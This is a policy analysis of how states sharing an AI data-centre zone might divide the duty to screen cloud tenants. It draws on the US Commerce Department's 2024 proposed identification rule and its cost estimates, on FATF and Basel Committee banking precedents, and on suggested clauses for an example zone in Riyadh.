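Suppose 10,000 honest companies apply to rent machines, and each state's screen wrongly stops 2 percent of them. (These figures are invented.) A single screen stops 200 companies. If all three states screen independently and any of them can refuse, a company's chance of getting in is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.9412, so the three screens together stop about 588 companies.

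In practice the screens would not be fully independent. A company whose name resembles one on a sanctions list might well fail all three. If the mistakes overlapped completely, the total would still be 200, and if they never overlapped it would be 600. The more the states' lists and definitions differ, the less the screens' mistakes will overlap.

The individual who holds 24 percent of the example tenant is a beneficial owner under the EU's test but perhaps not under the 2024 proposed rule, so two officials could reach different decisions from the same ownership chart.

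Repeating the check should catch more dishonest applicants. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and a careful screen misses 10 percent. One such screen lets 100 through, while three independent ones let through only one. But a state that expects the others to catch its mistakes may put in less effort. If each screen misses half, the three together let through 125, which is more than one careful screen would. If every state skips the check because it assumes another has done it, all 1,000 get through.

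### What the checks would cost

The Department of Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposed rule would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate assumes that 20 cloud providers each open 100 accounts a year that need a check. That total of 2,000 accounts is hard to believe, since the rule would cover even free trials and Commerce thought that four large companies dominated the market. The high estimate adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which Commerce did not expect the rule to affect. Neither estimate includes what foreign resellers would spend on their own programmes.

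The costs per company are more useful for judging a zone. Commerce estimated that a single check would cost about $39, and that a company would spend between $4,872 and $39,624 a year updating its written procedure. An operator with 50 new tenants a year would spend about $1,950 on checks and at least $4,872 on the procedure. If three states each required a different procedure, the operator would save more from a common procedure than from checking each tenant only once.

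The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that Commerce had greatly underestimated the burden. It said that a census category of more than 17,000 companies fit the rule's definition better. One of its members estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. Commerce had allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440.

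The coalition is probably more accurate about a company that takes thousands of small orders online, because it would have to rebuild its sign-up system. An operator that negotiates a contract with each large tenant could have its sales staff collect the documents.

Delay could cost such an operator more than the paperwork does. The coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days to complete a review, though the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for these reviews. The coalition also relies on banks' costs while doubting, elsewhere in the same filing, that their rules are a useful comparison. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s standing idle for 31 days would cost the operator about $1.5 million. If three states each took 31 days and worked one after another, the loss would be about $4.5 million.

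### How banks rely on each other's checks

Banks often take on customers whom another firm has already identified. Recommendation 17 of FATF (2012), the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering, lets countries allow a bank to rely on that firm's work. The bank must obtain the information immediately, make sure it can get copies of the documents on request, and satisfy itself that the other firm is supervised for such checks. The bank remains responsible if the check was wrong, and it cannot rely on the other firm to monitor the account.

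An operator in a zone could follow the same rule. It would avoid repeating a good check but would still have a reason to find out whether it was good. US bank regulators are more lenient, and generally do not hold a bank responsible for another regulated institution's failure if the bank relied on it reasonably and the institution certifies its programme every year. In a zone, that approach could leave nobody to punish, because the firm that made the mistake might be in a country with no such regulator.

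A simpler kind of repetition arises when a company opens another account at the same bank. Under a proposal of 17 November 2026 from the US Treasury's FinCEN, the bank would not have to collect the owners' details again each time, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal would write into the rules an exemption that took effect on 13 February. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, reports that FinCEN thought the exemption unlikely to undermine its risk-based approach.

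This is a sensible precedent for a tenant that adds machines to an existing order. It does not help a tenant that moves to another operator, because the exemption applies to repeat accounts at one institution.

FATF's Recommendation 18 requires a bank to ensure that its foreign branches and majority-owned subsidiaries apply measures consistent with its home country's requirements. Under an interpretive note, if the host country's rules are less strict, the bank should apply the home country's rules as far as local law permits. If local law prevents this, the bank must tell its home supervisor, which may eventually ask it to close the operation.

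Commerce borrowed the Customer Identification Program from banking but left out this rule, which would have extended its proposal to the Saudi subsidiary in the example zone.

### What bank supervisors learned about gaps

Supervisors also had to decide which of them would watch a bank's foreign offices. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from large economies, addressed this in its *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), known as the Concordat. The Concordat starts from the principle that no foreign office should escape supervision. Responsibility for supervising solvency, a bank's ability to cover its debts, depends on the office's legal form. The parent's supervisor takes the lead for a branch, the parent's and host country's supervisors share responsibility for a subsidiary, and the supervisor in the country of incorporation usually takes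 the lead for a joint venture.

The Concordat also covers inadequate supervision. If the host's supervision is inadequate, the parent's supervisor should extend its own or discourage the bank from staying. If the parent's supervision is inadequate, the host should discourage or forbid the office, or it can set conditions. The committee also foresaw that one state might classify an office as a bank while the other did not. A similar gap could arise in a zone if the home state regulated the operator as a cloud provider and the host state regarded it as a landlord.

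The Concordat was only guidance, and the case of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International showed its limits. The bank's holding company was in Luxembourg and its main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but it did much of its business from London. No single supervisor oversaw the whole group effectively, and regulators in several countries closed it in July 1991 after discovering a huge fraud.

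The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups*, issued a year later in 1992, require both the home and the host supervisor to consent before a bank opens a foreign office. The two supervisors must first agree that each can gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory. If neither proposes a different division of responsibilities, the Concordat's division applies. A zone agreement could copy this default, so that a state that never replied to a letter would still have a duty.

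Other parts of the banking system would be harder to copy. Recommendation 17 depends on the other firm being supervised, and cloud providers generally have no supervisor for customer identification. The tenant's bank in Singapore does have one, so with the tenant's consent, an operator could ask the bank for its file on who owns the tenant. But the bank would gain little by helping and might worry about liability. It also would not know who logs in to the rented machines.

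Bank supervisors also all want to keep a bank from failing, whereas the three states in a zone may disagree about whom the checks should stop. The United States wants to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, but Saudi Arabia may welcome the same companies as customers.

The banking model has no equivalent of a guest state. Under FATF's Recommendation 27, a supervisor should be able to inspect a bank, demand its records and withdraw its licence. In a zone, the guest state's law might authorise an inspection while Saudi Arabia controlled the entrance and only the United States could fine the parent company.

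### Four ways to divide the duty

If a cloud provider's home state took the lead, a US company could follow one procedure everywhere, and the United States could fine the parent company regardless of any immunity the data hall had. The United States would first have to extend its identification rule to foreign subsidiaries.

The home state's inspectors would rely mostly on documents. Under the AGORA text of the 2024 proposed rule, Commerce would be able to examine written programmes and request audits, and a wilful violation could bring a $1 million fine or 20 years in prison. But according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, Commerce expected to need only two full-time employees to monitor compliance. They would be unlikely to notice if a reseller in Riyadh had invented its customers. Letting the home state lead also fails when operators in the same zone have different home states,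 because a tenant that dislikes one operator's questions can go to another.

**Letting the guest state lead** would give every operator in an extended hub the same rule. Supporters could argue that operators who want a state's privacy law should also accept its screening duties. An EU member acting as the guest state could apply the ownership test that its banks will have to use from July 2027.

The guest state's inspectors would need Saudi permission to work in the kingdom, and a fine would be hard to collect from an operator with no assets in the EU. The guest state also has little reason to be strict, since an attack launched from Riyadh may not harm it and a lenient rule may attract business. Shipping has a similar problem with "flags of convenience", the registries of states that supervise their ships lightly. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to coordinate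 inspections of foreign ships in their own ports. In a virtual hub, each tenant could have a different guest state, so the operator would again face several sets of rules.

**Having the host state lead** has strong practical advantages. Saudi Arabia could send an officer to the operator's Riyadh office the same day and could cancel the operator's approval. Its rule could also cover a Saudi company with its own machines, a case the US identification proposal leaves out.

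The main objection is that Saudi officials might use the tenant list for other purposes, such as learning which foreign companies store sensitive data there. Saudi Arabia also benefits from full data halls, so it might be lenient with a large tenant. If US officials suspected such leniency, they would want their own check, and tenants would again be checked twice. The hall's immunity could also stop Saudi inspectors, unless the agreement made an exception for customer records.

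With one shared file, the operator would collect and verify the facts once, and each state would apply its own rules to them. No state would have to accept another's judgment about a tenant. The proposed rule would allow a modest form of sharing by letting a US reseller adopt its supplier's written programme. The reseller would not have to write its own, but it would still have to check its own customers.

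A shared file reduces factual mistakes but not mistakes of judgment. Suppose half of each screen's 2 percent error rate comes from wrong facts and half from wrong decisions. With a shared file, an honest company faces one 1 percent risk of a factual mistake and three 1 percent risks of a wrong decision. Out of 10,000 honest companies, the three screens would then stop about 394 instead of 588 (1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup> = 0.0394).

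With a single check, someone with a forged certificate has to fool only one checker. A single collection of passports and ownership charts is also an attractive target for thieves. Each state could punish breaches of its own rules, but one authority would still need the power to inspect the file and the operator's methods. In the example zone, Saudi Arabia is best placed to do that, with an independent auditor to reassure the other two states.

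### Clauses for the example zone

The table applies a shared file to the example zone. The time limits are suggestions.

| Clause | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Who screens | The operator checks every tenant before giving it full access, and remains liable if it relies on another firm's check |
| Standard | The operator uses the EU test for individual owners and also records where the ultimate parent has its headquarters; if two rules differ, it follows the stricter one |
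| Which list prevails | The UN list overrides the agreement; the operator also refuses tenants on the EU or Saudi terrorism lists; neither state may demand a boycott check |
| Access to records | The immunity protects tenants' data but not the operator's customer file, which both states may inspect |
| Notice of refusals | The operator tells both states within five working days and gives its reason |
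| Audit | An independent auditor tests a sample of files every year and reports to both states |
| Suspension of a tenant | Either state may suspend access for ten days; a longer suspension needs a decision by both, unless a sanctions list requires it |
| What follows a failure | The operator first has to correct the fault, then faces a fine, a ban on new tenants and finally loss of its own approval |

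Under these terms, the operator would identify both the Chinese company that owns 60 percent of the tenant and the individual behind that company before supplying 1,000 chips. Neither is on a sanctions list in this example, so Saudi Arabia and the EU member could accept the tenant. The operator would still need a US licence to supply all 1,000 chips.

Suppose the EU member later suspects the tenant of an attack and Saudi Arabia disagrees. The EU member could suspend the tenant for ten days, which would give investigators time to preserve evidence. If the two states still disagreed after that, the tenant would get its access back. The agreement should also protect the operator from damages claims if it carries out the suspension in good faith. Otherwise the operator might hesitate while an attack continued.

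A tenant refused by one operator may try the next. Warning the next operator of the refusal would help to stop a dishonest tenant, but it would also spread a mistake about an honest one. The notice should therefore distinguish a company that did not send its papers from one whose owner appears on a sanctions list. According to AGORA, the 2024 proposed rule would let a US provider share threat information with other US providers and relevant industry groups, but this provision does not mention sharing it with a Saudi company in the next hall. The agreement would have to permit an exchange with that company, and the GDPR would also apply if the notice named an individual.

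Banks must not tell customers that they have reported a suspicion about them, and FATF's Recommendation 21 protects banks that report in good faith. A zone could adopt both rules. But a tenant cannot easily challenge a refusal without knowing the reason, so the agreement could let the independent auditor review the file on the tenant's behalf. The auditor could correct a case of mistaken identity without revealing an investigation.

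The penalty clause should apply to one operator at a time. Ending the whole agreement would be such a drastic step that an operator might not believe either state would take it.

The United States would not be a party to this agreement, so it could still insist on its own check. But the Bureau of Industry and Security could accept the shared file as the screening procedure for the zone's chip licence, provided it received the auditor's reports and the information it needed about ultimate parents. The operator could then avoid a second procedure, although the bureau would still make its own decision about the tenant.

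The United States has already discussed access to computing power with both Gulf states. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi and said they would work together to regulate access to its computing power, which they reserved for large US cloud companies and other approved providers. A US–Saudi memorandum on AI followed in November 2025, which the White House said would give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. Arrangements like these could include a clause on tenants, but approving a cloud company does not settle who must check its customers.

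### Special measures against a badly screened zone

If adopted, the 2024 proposed rule would also let the United States act against a zone that attackers used. Under § 7.307, the Secretary of Commerce could forbid US cloud providers to open or keep certain accounts, or set conditions on those accounts. The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to find a connection with malicious cyber activity, so careless screening alone would not be enough.

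One measure targets a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of foreign persons either offer US cloud products that attackers use or obtain such products for use in attacks. The other targets a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the effect on legitimate business and on US providers' ability to compete.

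The measure against a jurisdiction would be a poor fit for a zone. A single data centre probably does not count as a jurisdiction, so the Secretary would have to name Saudi Arabia. The measure mainly concerns customers located in the named jurisdiction, wherever their machines are. It could therefore cut off a Riyadh hospital that rents US servers in Virginia but leave out a Singapore company that rents machines in Riyadh. (The AGORA text has a further phrase about accounts "for or on behalf of a foreign person", which could cover the Singapore company if read literally. The Department of Commerce's preamble limits this to foreign persons in the named jurisdiction.)

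The measure against a particular person would be more precise. If a Saudi reseller kept renting US capacity to attackers, the Secretary could order its US supplier to close the account. If the US company ran the hall as a branch, the Secretary could order it to drop a named tenant. But the operator in the example zone is a Saudi subsidiary with its own machines, so the measure would not cover its contracts with tenants. The Secretary could restrict any capacity the subsidiary rented from its US parent, but only after linking the subsidiary to attacks that used US cloud products.

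The measures would also be slow. Under AGORA's text, a measure is imposed as soon as the Secretary issues a determination, but no provider has to act on it for 180 days. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce wrote that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication. Even 30 days is long enough for an attacker to finish and leave. A measure would last for up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, so it would be more useful for pressing a host or reseller to improve its screening than for stopping an attack.

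When judging a jurisdiction, the Secretary would have to consider whether it has a legal-assistance treaty with the United States and how easily US officials have obtained information there. Saudi Arabia could therefore reduce the risk of a special measure by ensuring that the zone's immunity did not block lawful requests for customer records. Its agreement with the EU member would also need to allow those requests, because Article 48 of the GDPR could otherwise give the operator a reason to refuse them.
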